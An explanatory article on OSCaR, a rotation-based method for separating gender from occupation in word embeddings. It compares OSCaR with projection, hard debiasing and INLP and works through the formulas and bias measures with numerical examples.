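# OSCaR: reducing bias in word embeddings without a list of protected words

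## Word embeddings, gender directions and how bias is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Language software computes with these lists rather than spellings because words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "car" is close to "automobile". The numbers come from statistics of human writing, so they reflect the associations common in that writing as well as the meanings of words. In widely used embeddings, "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "doctor" is closer to "man", although neither word specifies a gender.

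OSCaR, short for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification, is a method for weakening links like these. Earlier methods mostly deleted gender from the embedding. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCAR*, proposed rotating the word vectors instead, so that gender and occupation point in unrelated directions and the embedding keeps both. They presented the method in 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Its main appeal is that it doesn't require a list of words that should keep their gender.

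Bias in embeddings has practical consequences, most visibly in hiring. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes current job-matching systems as relying on embeddings. The software turns a résumé and a job description into vectors and ranks candidates by how close the two are. If gender alone moves a woman's résumé away from "engineer", she ranks lower before a recruiter or any business rule is involved. Yadav audited embeddings, not hiring decisions, so this describes how harm could occur, not how many people were harmed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the standard textbook, classifies such cases as allocational harm, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, as distinct from representational harm, where a system demeans or ignores a group.

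Removing names and pronouns only partly hides an applicant's gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, ran 24,000 synthetic résumés through nine embedding models, from older ones such as GloVe to OpenAI's. With the biographies intact, a classifier identified the applicant's gender correctly at least 96.9% of the time. With names, pronouns and titles removed, its accuracy was still between 74.5% and 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on job data does not necessarily remove bias either. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) reports statistically significant gender–occupation associations both in a general model and in the version fine-tuned on such data.

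### Vectors, cosines and directions

The simplest way to make a word vector is to count neighbours. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times in a body of text, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice, so its vector is (442, 8, 2). "Digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This sum is the dot product, written a · b. It favours long vectors, and frequent words have long vectors, so one divides by the two lengths:

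cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal, and the O in OSCaR stands for "orthogonal".

Embeddings used in practice are shorter and denser than tables of counts. GloVe, which most of the OSCaR experiments use, gives each word 300 numbers derived from web text. Newer models such as BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

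None of GloVe's 300 numbers stands for gender. Gender is spread over all of them, and to get hold of it researchers look for a direction. Take the vector for "he" and subtract the vector for "she". Much of what the two words share (both are singular pronouns for a person) cancels out, and what remains is largely the difference in gender. Scaled to length 1, the result is a concept direction:

v = (he − she) / |he − she|

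The dot product of any word's vector with v gives the word's gender component, which is positive if the word leans towards "he" and negative if it leans towards "she". OSCaR also needs an occupation direction, which is the first principal component (the main line of variation) of the vectors for ten occupation words.

A gender direction drawn from "he" to "she" cannot represent people who are neither. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not restricted to male and female, but they write that English embeddings represent other genders poorly or not at all. Their experiments cover only male versus female, in English. Most research on this subject has the same limitation.

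A famous finding about word embeddings is that the differences between vectors carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", provided the search excludes the three input words. The same arithmetic can also produce stereotypes. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "man" from "computer programmer", added "woman", and found that the closest occupation was "homemaker".

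### Links to break and links to keep

The same geometry produces the good answer "queen" and the bad answer "homemaker"; the difference lies in what the words mean. A matriarch is a woman by definition, so software that fails to connect "matriarch" with "woman" has lost part of the word's meaning. This is a definitional association. A nurse can be of any gender, so the link between "nurse" and "woman" is a stereotypical association. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Dev, 2020), the doctoral dissertation that contains an early account of OSCaR, defines bias as invalid, stereotypical associations with attributes such as gender, race or age.

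An inference can be invalid here even when the association behind it is statistically accurate. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took 50 occupation words and compared how strongly GloVe associates them with female words with the share of women in those jobs in US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, so GloVe reflects the gender make-up of these occupations fairly well. The problem arises when software uses such an association to infer the gender of a particular nurse.

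The line between the two kinds of association is also less clear for some words than for "nurse" and "matriarch". For one test, Dev and colleagues compiled a list of definitionally male words, each with a female partner, such as "poet" and "poetess". Nine of the male words, including "poet", "manager", "mayor" and "governor", also appear in another of their tests as occupations that should imply nothing about gender. Both choices are defensible, since "manageress" exists and many managers are women. But if careful researchers classify the same word both ways in one paper, a complete and correct list of words that should keep their gender would be hard to compile.

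Debiasing methods use two kinds of word list. Seed words are the few words, such as "he" and "she", from which a method computes a direction. Protected words are words, such as "matriarch", that a method leaves unchanged because gender is part of their meaning. Every method discussed here needs seed words. Hard debiasing, the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and INLP, a 2020 method that removes gender in repeated rounds, also need protected words. INLP's list of gendered words has 1,425 entries.

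OSCaR dispenses with protected words only. It actually needs more seed lists than its rivals, two instead of one, because it has two directions to find:

- for gender: he, she
- for occupation: scientist, doctor, nurse, secretary, maid, dancer, cleaner, advocate, player, banker

OSCaR needs no list of protected words, but someone still has to choose its twelve input words, so the description "without predefined word lists" is not literally true. Linear projection doesn't need protected words either, but it removes the gender direction from every word in the vocabulary, including words like "matriarch" that are gendered by definition as well as words like "nurse" that are not. OSCaR is supposed to remove the stereotypical associations and keep the definitional ones, so testing it requires a way to measure both.

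### Measuring bias inside the embedding: WEAT

The usual measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant", and put cosines in the place of reaction times. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say, stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male words and female words). For each target word w, one computes how much closer it lies to A than to B:

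s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The score compares the two target sets, in units of the overall spread:

WEAT = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

A small example with invented cosines, where A contains only "he" and B only "she":

| Target word | Set | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
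| engineer | X | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| lawyer | X | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| receptionist | Y | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The averages of s are 0.15 for X and −0.15 for Y, a difference of 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.158, gives a score of about 1.90. A score of zero would mean no measured association, and the maximum is 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues got 1.81 in GloVe when they tested male and female first names against words for career and family.

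Because WEAT divides by the spread, the score would still be 1.90 if every value of s in the table shrank to a tenth. WEAT measures how cleanly the two groups separate rather than how much gender the words contain, so a method could remove nine tenths of each word's lean without lowering its score. When Dev and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times on random sets of words, the scores averaged 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.33. A score of 0.2 or 0.3 is therefore within the range that random words produce, and the ranking of methods within that range probably means little. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

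Researchers still use WEAT. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job postings in two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, and reports stereotypical associations. Yadav, who audited embeddings for the same industry, decided against using it, reasoning that a test built for short lists of single words is poorly suited to whole résumés.

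### Measuring bias in what a model infers

A more basic objection to WEAT is that hardly anyone uses an embedding's cosines directly. The vectors go into a larger model, which transforms them several times before producing an answer, and a bias that looks small in the geometry may not be small in the model's output. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces a test of the output. It uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral to it.

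The premise "The doctor bought a bagel" can be paired with the hypotheses "The woman bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The premise doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so it neither entails nor contradicts either hypothesis, and the right answer is neutral both times. A model that leans towards entailment for one gender and contradiction for the other has inferred gender from the word "doctor".

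The 2019 paper gives full figures for the premise that a driver owns a cabinet. For the hypothesis that the man owns a cabinet, a model built on GloVe assigned probabilities of 0.497 to entailment, 0.238 to neutral and 0.264 to contradiction. For the hypothesis that the woman owns a cabinet, the probabilities were 0.040, 0.306 and 0.654. The most probable label was therefore entailment for the man and contradiction for the woman, which amounts to predicting that the driver is a man.

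Dev and colleagues generated over two million such pairs from a template, combining 164 occupations with 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words (man and woman, guy and girl, gentleman and lady). They left out occupations like "nun" and "salesman", for which neutral would be the wrong answer. Two scores sum up the results:

- Net Neutral is the average probability that the model gives to "neutral".
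- Fraction Neutral is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable of the three labels.

For the two driver sentences, Net Neutral is (0.238 + 0.306) / 2 = 0.272, and Fraction Neutral is 0 because neutral is not the most probable label in either. An unbiased model would ideally score 1 on both measures. Over the whole collection, the GloVe model scored 0.387 on Net Neutral and 0.394 on Fraction Neutral. The two scores can differ because Net Neutral changes with any shift in the model's confidence, while Fraction Neutral changes only when the most probable label does.

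These scores only partly describe the embedding, because they also depend on the model trained on top of it. In the OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues trained NLI models with the same GloVe vectors on two different sets of example sentences. Net Neutral was 0.321 with the Stanford set, SNLI, and 0.072 with another, MultiNLI. The vectors were identical, so they can't explain the gap. The researchers chose SNLI for their experiments because of this gap, and a neutrality score is meaningful only when compared with another from the same set-up. Some changes in score are also noise. In the 2019 experiments, deleting a randomly chosen direction from GloVe lowered Net Neutral from 0.387 to an average of 0.362.

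A model could also get a perfect score on both measures by answering "neutral" to everything, including questions where neutral is wrong. Debiasing can push a model in that direction. Given the premise "A matriarch sold a watch" and the hypothesis "A woman sold a watch", the GloVe model in the OSCaR paper gave the correct answer, entailment, a probability of 97%. After debiasing by projection, that probability fell to 16% and "neutral" became the most likely answer, at 62%. Dev and colleagues therefore added two tests in which a high score means that definitional gender has been preserved: WEAT* for the vectors and SIRT for the inferences.

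## Removing the gender direction, with and without a list of protected words

Before OSCaR, researchers disagreed about which words to change when removing gender from trained word vectors. Some removed the gender direction from the whole vocabulary, including "matriarch". Others first chose which words should keep their gender and left those unchanged. Dev and colleagues object to both approaches, but there are serious arguments for each.

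### Removing gender from every word

Linear projection (LP) takes each word vector w and subtracts its component along the gender direction v:

w' = w − ⟨w, v⟩v

The brackets ⟨w, v⟩ stand for the dot product, and v has length 1. To see the effect, imagine an embedding with only two numbers per word, where the first number is gender (positive for male) and the second is everything else. The gender direction is then v = (1, 0). If "nurse" has the vector (−0.5, 0.8), its gender component is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.5, and projection gives

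w' = (−0.5, 0.8) − (−0.5) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Here is the same operation on a few more words, all with invented numbers:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| doctor | (0.3, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| woman | (−0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| man | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| matriarch | (−0.7, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| patriarch | (0.7, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |

"Nurse" and "doctor" no longer lean toward a gender and still differ from each other, as intended. But "woman" and "man" are now at the same point, so "matriarch" is equally close to both and can't be distinguished from "patriarch". A real embedding has hundreds more dimensions, which keep many such pairs at least somewhat apart.

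Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, argued for applying this operation to every word. It is one line of algebra and runs automatically, without anyone having to judge individual words. It removes one of 300 dimensions, which should hardly affect what the embedding can express. They expected "he" and "she" to end up in nearly the same place, like synonyms, and "man" to stay further from "woman" because "man" has uses that "woman" lacks, as in "mankind" or "oh man". In most of their tests, LP also reduced bias more than the list-based method of 2016.

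Projecting out the gender direction does limited damage to the rest of the embedding. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Null It Out* that the projection changes the distance between two words by at most the difference between their gender components, so two words that lean equally towards "she" stay exactly as far apart as before.

There is also a theoretical argument that projection does the right thing. Methods like GloVe start from a table M, whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly the words w and x occur together. They look for vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. Each word gets two vectors, one for itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words, and M(w, x) is approximately the dot product of w's own vector with x's neighbour vector. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, call a word w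 unbiased with respect to "he" and "she" if M(w, he) = M(w, she). Now suppose that the vectors reproduce the table perfectly and that every neighbour vector is the word's own vector times a constant λ. Then

M(w, he) − M(w, she) = λ⟨w, he − she⟩

Projection removes w's component along he − she, so the right-hand side becomes zero and the left-hand side must be zero too. Under these conditions, projecting the vectors has the same effect as training them on text in which w occurs equally with "he" and "she".

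The theorem assumes that the embedding reproduces the table perfectly, which practical embeddings don't do, and the proof fails if one first rescales the vectors to length 1, as many people do. The guarantee also covers only the word pairs that define the direction. Removing he − she guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. Still, the theorem gives LP a justification that a purely geometric method would lack.

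The main argument against protecting a list of words is that an exempt word keeps whatever stereotype its vector contained, so any word listed by mistake stays biased. LP avoids this problem because it exempts no words. It also did not hurt ordinary performance when Dev and colleagues tested it in 2019, and the GloVe model's score on the standard SNLI test rose from 86.98 to 87.20 after projection. The idea remains current, and Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) include projection to a bias-free subspace in their survey of methods for large language models in *FairLangProc*, a software package for measuring and reducing bias.

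### What happens to "matriarch"

The theorem also makes the drawback of LP easy to see. The definition of "unbiased" applies to "matriarch" just as it does to "nurse". A text that is unbiased in this sense would associate "matriarch" with "he" as often as with "she", and a model trained on it could hardly learn what the word means.

That is roughly what happened in the example of the matriarch who sold a watch, where projection cut the model's confidence in the correct answer, "entailment", from 97% to 16%. "Neutral" received 62%, which leaves 22% for "contradiction", more than for "entailment". "Neutral" would have been the correct answer for "nurse", and the model had begun to treat "matriarch" and "nurse" alike.

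Dev and colleagues expect similar trouble with "pregnant", which loses some of its connection to "female" and "mother". That could hurt coreference resolution, which involves working out which person a word like "she" refers to. But the matriarch sentence is an unusually bad case. Over about 47,000 sentence pairs of this kind, the average probability of the correct answer fell only from 89.5% to 81.0%.

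Dev and Phillips had anticipated the objection in 2019. They suggested that changing definitionally gendered words might not be a problem at all, since projection would remove only the part of the meaning that one wanted to remove. Both of them are also authors of the OSCaR paper, which calls projection too aggressive, so they had evidently changed their minds. I don't think either position is right for every use. — 

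Moving "matriarch" closer to "patriarch" does little harm to a program that ranks résumés, but it removes gender information needed to resolve pronouns or translate a family history.

Dev and Phillips also tried a compromise, in which each word keeps a share of its gender component that depends on the length of the rest of its vector. This needs no list of protected words, but its results were close to those of plain projection.

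### Hard debiasing: protect some words, project the rest

The best-known method that uses protected words is hard debiasing (HD), from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). It was designed to make "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she" without weakening the link between "man" and "father". HD finds a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as she–he, and then goes through four steps.

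The first step is to make a list by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected 26,377 common lower-case entries from a Google News embedding of three million words and phrases. They looked these up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and kept every word whose definition contained one of fourteen gendered words, such as "female", "boy" or "husband". This produced hundreds of candidates, but some were wrong, such as "mating", which has "male" and "female" in its definition but applies to both. The researchers read through the candidates and kept 218 words, including "he", "his", "matriarch" and "ballerina".

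Bolukbasi and colleagues then used a classifier to find more protected words among the other three million or so entries. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary, to tell the 218 words from the rest of the 26,377. The SVM added 6,231 entries, for a total of 6,449 protected words and phrases.

The classifier labelled well over 99% of the test words correctly, but gendered words are so rare that a program that called every word neutral would do the same. When the researchers gave gendered and neutral words equal weight, accuracy was 95.12%. But a classifier that made errors on 4.88% of each group would still wrongly protect about 1,280 of the 26,159 neutral words, nearly six times the number of gendered words. The F-score, which combines the share of selected words that are gendered with the share of gendered words found,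 was 0.627. A classifier with that score might get 37% of its selections wrong and miss 37% of the gendered words.

In the third step, neutralising, HD projects every unprotected word as LP does and rescales the result to length 1. The fourth step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Even after projection, "babysit" may be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because the pair's vectors differ in more than the gender direction. HD therefore replaces the non-gender parts of the two vectors with their average and sets their gender parts to equal and opposite values.

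In the two-number embedding, let "grandmother" be (−0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" (0.8, 0.6) and the neutralised "babysit" (0, 1). The dot product of "babysit" with "grandmother" is 0.8, and with "grandfather" 0.6. The average of the two second numbers is 0.7, and the first number must then be ±√(1 − 0.7²) = ±0.714 to give a vector of length 1. So "grandmother" becomes (−0.714, 0.7) and "grandfather" becomes (0.714, 0.7). The dot product with "babysit" is now 0.7 for both, and the two words still differ in gender. (The OSCaR paper describes this step the other way round, with the difference lying outside the gender direction. The original formula puts it entirely inside.)

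Equalising also removes differences worth keeping. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their method erases this distinction. They considered the loss acceptable. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 he–she analogies to be stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same.

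"Matriarch" is on the original list of 218 protected words, so HD as originally designed would not have removed its gender. The example is therefore evidence against LP, not against protected lists.

### INLP: remove many directions

Both LP and HD assume that a direction chosen by people captures gender well enough. Ravfogel and colleagues doubted this. In their experiments, gender was spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions, most of which nobody would think of. Their method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), learns the directions from data:

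1. Rank 150,000 common GloVe words by their component along he − she. Take the 7,500 that lean most towards "he", the 7,500 that lean most towards "she", and 7,500 with almost no lean.
2. Train a linear SVM to tell the three groups apart.
3. Project all vectors so that the information this classifier used is gone.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat for 35 rounds.

INLP is named for its third step, which moves every word into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that the classifier maps to zero. When the classifier uses a single direction, this step is the same as LP with a learned v in place of he − she.

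To check whether INLP works better merely because it removes more directions, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as mother–father. A new linear classifier could still identify a word's original gender lean 80.7% of the time after the hand-picked removal, but only 54.4% after INLP, so learning the directions clearly helped. The need for so many rounds is less certain, because *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

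It is debatable whether INLP belongs with the list-based methods. Dev and colleagues describe it as leaving a long list of gendered words unchanged, and they took that list from the files published with INLP's code. But the original paper's description of the method mentions no exemptions, and its appendix shows gendered words changing like the others. The nearest neighbour of "himself" was "him" before INLP and "herself" afterwards. First names moved towards surnames and places. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia". INLP as originally described is a more thorough version of LP, and only the version that Dev and colleagues tested needs a protected list.

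### What each method needs from its user

Dev and colleagues summarise the requirements as follows:

| | LP | HD | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found | 1 | 1 | one after another | 2 |
| Word lists for finding directions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Word lists for debiasing | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The bottom row includes lists that the software produces itself, so the list-based methods look more laborious than they are. For HD, Dev and colleagues count one hand-made list and three that follow from it: the words to neutralise, the pairs to equalise and the words to leave alone. For INLP, they describe a starting list and a second list generated from it, but don't identify the third.

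The length of the lists matters more than their number. LP needs two words in these experiments and OSCaR needs twelve, while the hand-made list for HD has 218 and the one for INLP has 1,425. Naming ten occupations is also much easier than deciding for every word in English whether gender is part of its meaning. Someone would have to repeat that work for every other language and every other kind of bias. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) makes this last point in arguing that ready-made lists are bound to be incomplete, and proposes learning from dictionary definitions instead.

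### The case against protected lists

Dev and colleagues object to protected lists mainly because nobody can foresee every word with a legitimate gender component. Using a classifier to extend a short list doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier learns from the biased vectors. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, point out that HD's classifier labelled "blondes" as gendered by definition. The classifier had apparently learned a stereotype, which was then protected from removal.

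Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" wrongly included on the extended list. To measure the effect of such errors, they counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived debiasing. With HD's list, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones survived (king is to queen as man is to woman), compared with 80.0% of the stereotypical ones (doctor is to nurse as man is to woman). The list is meant to preserve appropriate analogies while letting debiasing remove stereotypical ones. The same projection did much better with a different choice of protected words, so the projection itself did not cause the problem.

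Names are also difficult for HD, which equalises pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt", because a name like "Sophia" has no male counterpart. Some names aren't clearly male or female either. For one of their tests, Dev and colleagues took common male and female names from US records, and "Avery", "Riley" and "Charlie" appear on both lists.

Researchers disagree about whether names should be protected. Kumar and colleagues exempt them because they carry important information about gender. Dev and Phillips think names carry hidden bias and use them to find the direction to remove. Dev and Phillips's argument seems stronger to me for software that ranks job applicants, since a protected first name would give the ranking software the applicant's gender. Kumar and colleagues' argument seems stronger for software that has to connect "Sophia" with a later "she".

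Individual entries are open to dispute too. HD's list includes "beard", "lion", "deer", "maid" and "feminism". Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that choosing the words is partly subjective, and they mention that some women have beards. They also raise the problem of words with two meanings, such as "nursing", which can refer to a profession open to anyone or to breastfeeding a baby. An embedding like theirs has one vector for both meanings, so a list can only protect both or neither.

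The list of word pairs to equalise is also prone to mistakes. The version printed in the OSCaR paper matches "fella" with "granny", so equalising them would make their vectors differ only along the gender direction.

### The case for them

Several of these objections apply only to one list from 2016, and later researchers have built better lists. Kumar and colleagues use dictionaries instead of the biased vectors to decide which words to protect. Apart from names and a few other categories, their program protects a word only if more than half of the dictionaries define it with a gendered word such as "man" or "girl". They used two, WordNet and the Oxford dictionary, so both had to agree. This guards against oddities such as WordNet's definition of "vest" as a men's undergarment.

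Ethayarajh and colleagues need no labelled list. They compute one direction from definitional pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotypical pairs such as doctor–midwife, and project a word only if its component along the stereotypical direction is larger. With this rule, 94.9% of the strong appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotypical ones survived. The test may overstate the rule's benefit somewhat, because the second direction comes from the same kind of stereotypical pair that the test counts. But the improvement over 16.5% and 80.0% is so large that I would be surprised if it disappeared in a fairer test. The result suggests that protecting words can work well when the selection is good.

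A list also has the advantage that people can read it and argue about its entries, which they can't do with a purely geometric method. Anyone who thinks "lion" shouldn't be on a list of gendered words can delete it and run the method again. Ethayarajh and colleagues could criticise the entry "wolf_cub" because Bolukbasi and colleagues had published their extended list. LP and OSCaR also treat some words better than others, but one has to compute the effect on each word to find out which.

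Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, extend this idea. They adapt HD for Japanese and multiply the subtracted component by a number θ between 0 (no change) and 1 (full projection). Users can set θ separately for each category of words after seeing how it affects the results. They reason that people disagree about what counts as bias, so a method should let them see and change the choice.

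However, being able to inspect a list helps only if someone does so. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) re-examined Antoniak and Mimno's finding that the word lists used to measure bias can be biased and need careful checking before use. The paper is about measuring bias, but the warning applies equally to lists of protected words.

The choice of protected words also matters in the comparison with OSCaR. The main text of the OSCaR paper says that HD and INLP protect listed words that also occur in the tests, which would favour those methods. But the version of HD's list in the supplement omits "matriarch", "mother", "king" and other test words. If the experiments used that version, HD did not protect some of the words on which it was tested.

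OSCaR's choice of twelve words also deserves scrutiny. One of the ten that define its occupation direction is "maid", which HD protects as female by definition. OSCaR avoids having to decide which words in the whole vocabulary are gendered by definition, but it requires a second concept, occupation, and its results depend on how well those ten words represent it.

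## How OSCaR makes two concepts orthogonal

OSCaR includes occupation because Dev and colleagues attribute the bias to the link between two concepts. An embedding should represent both concepts, but their directions shouldn't overlap. In the 2020 dissertation, Dev wrote that the goal was to "uncouple these (and only these) associations" without disturbing the rest of the embedding.

Someone has to choose which concepts should be unrelated, and Dev and colleagues base that choice on the task. For example, a program that sorts résumés needs gender and occupation to be independent. The operation isn't specific to gender, so they expect it to work for other pairs, such as age and ability or religion and virtue, but they tested it only on gender and occupation.

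OSCaR turns each word by an amount that depends on its direction, which Dev and colleagues call a graded rotation. Words that point along the occupation direction turn the most, words that point along the gender direction stay where they are, and those in between turn by intermediate amounts. The amounts have to differ because turning the whole embedding by one angle would preserve every angle inside it, so two directions 60° apart would still be 60° apart.

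### The plane that contains both directions

The algorithm takes two directions of length 1, v1 and v2, each computed from seed words. In the paper's description of the method, v1 is gender and v2 is occupation. Any two directions that don't lie on one line span a plane, and OSCaR changes words only within that plane. It has four steps:

1. Find the direction v2' that lies in the plane at right angles to v1, on the same side as v2. To get it, subtract from v2 its component along v1 and scale the remainder to length 1:

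   v2' = (v2 − ⟨v1, v2⟩v1) / |v2 − ⟨v1, v2⟩v1|

2. Re-express every word vector x in new coordinates, of which the first is its component along v1 and the second its component along v2'.
3. Rotate the pair formed by these two coordinates, by an angle that depends on the word. Leave the remaining coordinates alone.
4. Convert the result back to the original coordinates.

Steps 2 and 4 only change coordinates. No single number in a GloVe vector stands for gender, so step 2 multiplies x by a 300 × 300 matrix U. The first two rows of U are v1 and v2', and the other 298 are any vectors of length 1 at right angles to these two and to each other. The product Ux is the same vector in the new coordinates, and the operation uses only its first two entries. Step 4 multiplies by the transpose of U (U with its rows and columns exchanged) to return to the original coordinates.

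So the 298 coordinates that stay fixed are coordinates in the new description. After the conversion back, all 300 of the original numbers may differ slightly. It makes no difference which 298 directions complete the matrix, and one can even do without them. If a word has the coordinates (a, b) in the plane before the rotation and (a', b') after it, its new vector is

x + (a' − a)v1 + (b' − b)v2'

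For each word this takes two dot products, one angle and a little arithmetic, and nobody has to retrain the embedding.

### How far each word turns

The angle between v1 and v2 is θ' = arccos⟨v1, v2⟩. v2 has to turn by θ = 90° − θ' to become orthogonal to v1.

The rotation of any other word depends on where it lies in the plane. Two measurements settle this. One is φ1, the angle between v1 and the part of the word's vector that lies in the plane. The other is d2, the component of that part along v2', which is positive if the word is on v2's side of the line through v1 and negative if it is on the opposite side. The four cases of the formula correspond to the four wedges into which the lines through v1 and v2 divide the plane:

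| The word lies between | Condition | Rotation θx |
|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | d2 > 0 and φ1 < θ' | θ × φ1 / θ' |
| v2 and −v1 | d2 > 0 and φ1 > θ' | θ × (180° − φ1) / (180° − θ') |
| −v1 and −v2 | d2 < 0 and φ1 ≥ 180° − θ' | θ × (180° − φ1) / θ' |
| −v2 and v1 | d2 < 0 and φ1 < 180° − θ' | θ × φ1 / (180° − θ') |

The word's coordinates (a, b) then become

a' = a cos θx − b sin θx

b' = a sin θx + b cos θx

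In every wedge, the rotation grows evenly from zero at the gender line to θ at the occupation line. The printed formula omits a few borderline positions, including that of v2 itself (φ1 = θ' with d2 > 0). The omission is harmless because the cases on either side both give the full rotation θ there.

A gender direction can run from "she" to "he" or from "he" to "she", and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing either direction doesn't change OSCaR's result, because the reversed direction lies on the same line. If the angle between the chosen directions is more than 90°, θ is negative and OSCaR rotates the word vectors the opposite way.

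### An example with an angle of 60°

Suppose v1 and v2 are 60° apart, so θ' = 60° and θ = 30°. In the new coordinates, v1 is (1, 0) and v2 is (0.5, 0.866). The component of v2 along v1 is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.866), and scaling this to length 1 gives v2' = (0, 1).

A word 30° from v1, on the same side as v2, lies between the two directions, so it rotates by 30° × 30/60 = 15°, to 45°. A word at 120° lies beyond v2, so it rotates by 30° × (180 − 120)/(180 − 60) = 15°, to 135°. The table also gives the gender component before and after the rotation, for vectors of length 1 that lie in the plane. Positive values mean the word leans towards "he".

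| | Angle before | Rotation | Angle after | Gender before | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (gender) | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Word A | 30° | 15° | 45° | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| v2 (occupation) | 60° | 30° | 90° | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Word B | 120° | 15° | 135° | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| −v1 | 180° | 0° | 180° | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Linear projection would also set the gender component of v2 to zero, but it would do the same to every other row, including the gender direction itself. After OSCaR, the gender and occupation directions still have length 1 and are at right angles.

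Suppose word A also has a third coordinate of 0.7, which represents all of its meaning outside the plane. Its full vector is (0.866, 0.5, 0.7) before the operation and (0.707, 0.707, 0.7) after it. Both vectors have a length of 1.22.

Word B already leaned towards "she", and OSCaR makes it lean further. Even a word at 90°, which has no gender component, would turn by 22.5° and acquire a gender component of −0.38. This happens because the occupation direction in the example leans towards "he", and OSCaR cancels that lean by turning the whole occupation side of the plane towards "she". OSCaR removes the lean of occupation as a concept, unlike projection, which removes the lean of each word separately.

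How much this matters depends on the angle in the real embedding, which the paper doesn't give. The example uses 60° only to simplify the arithmetic. If the true angle were 80°, the neutral word would end up at 99°, with a gender component of −0.16, and if it were 90°, OSCaR would change nothing. The effect on the cosine is also smaller for real words than in these examples, because most of a word's vector lies outside the plane.

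### Stretching one wedge and compressing the next

The formula becomes simpler if one looks at where words end up instead of how far they turn. For a word between v1 and v2, the new angle is

φ1 + θ × φ1/θ' = φ1 × (θ' + θ)/θ' = φ1 × 90°/θ'

In the example, this multiplies the angle by 1.5, so OSCaR stretches the 60° wedge between gender and occupation to 90°. To make room, the neighbouring wedge between v2 and −v1 shrinks from 120° to 90°, and every angle within it shrinks to three quarters of its size. The two wedges on the opposite side of the plane change in the same way, so all four become right angles.

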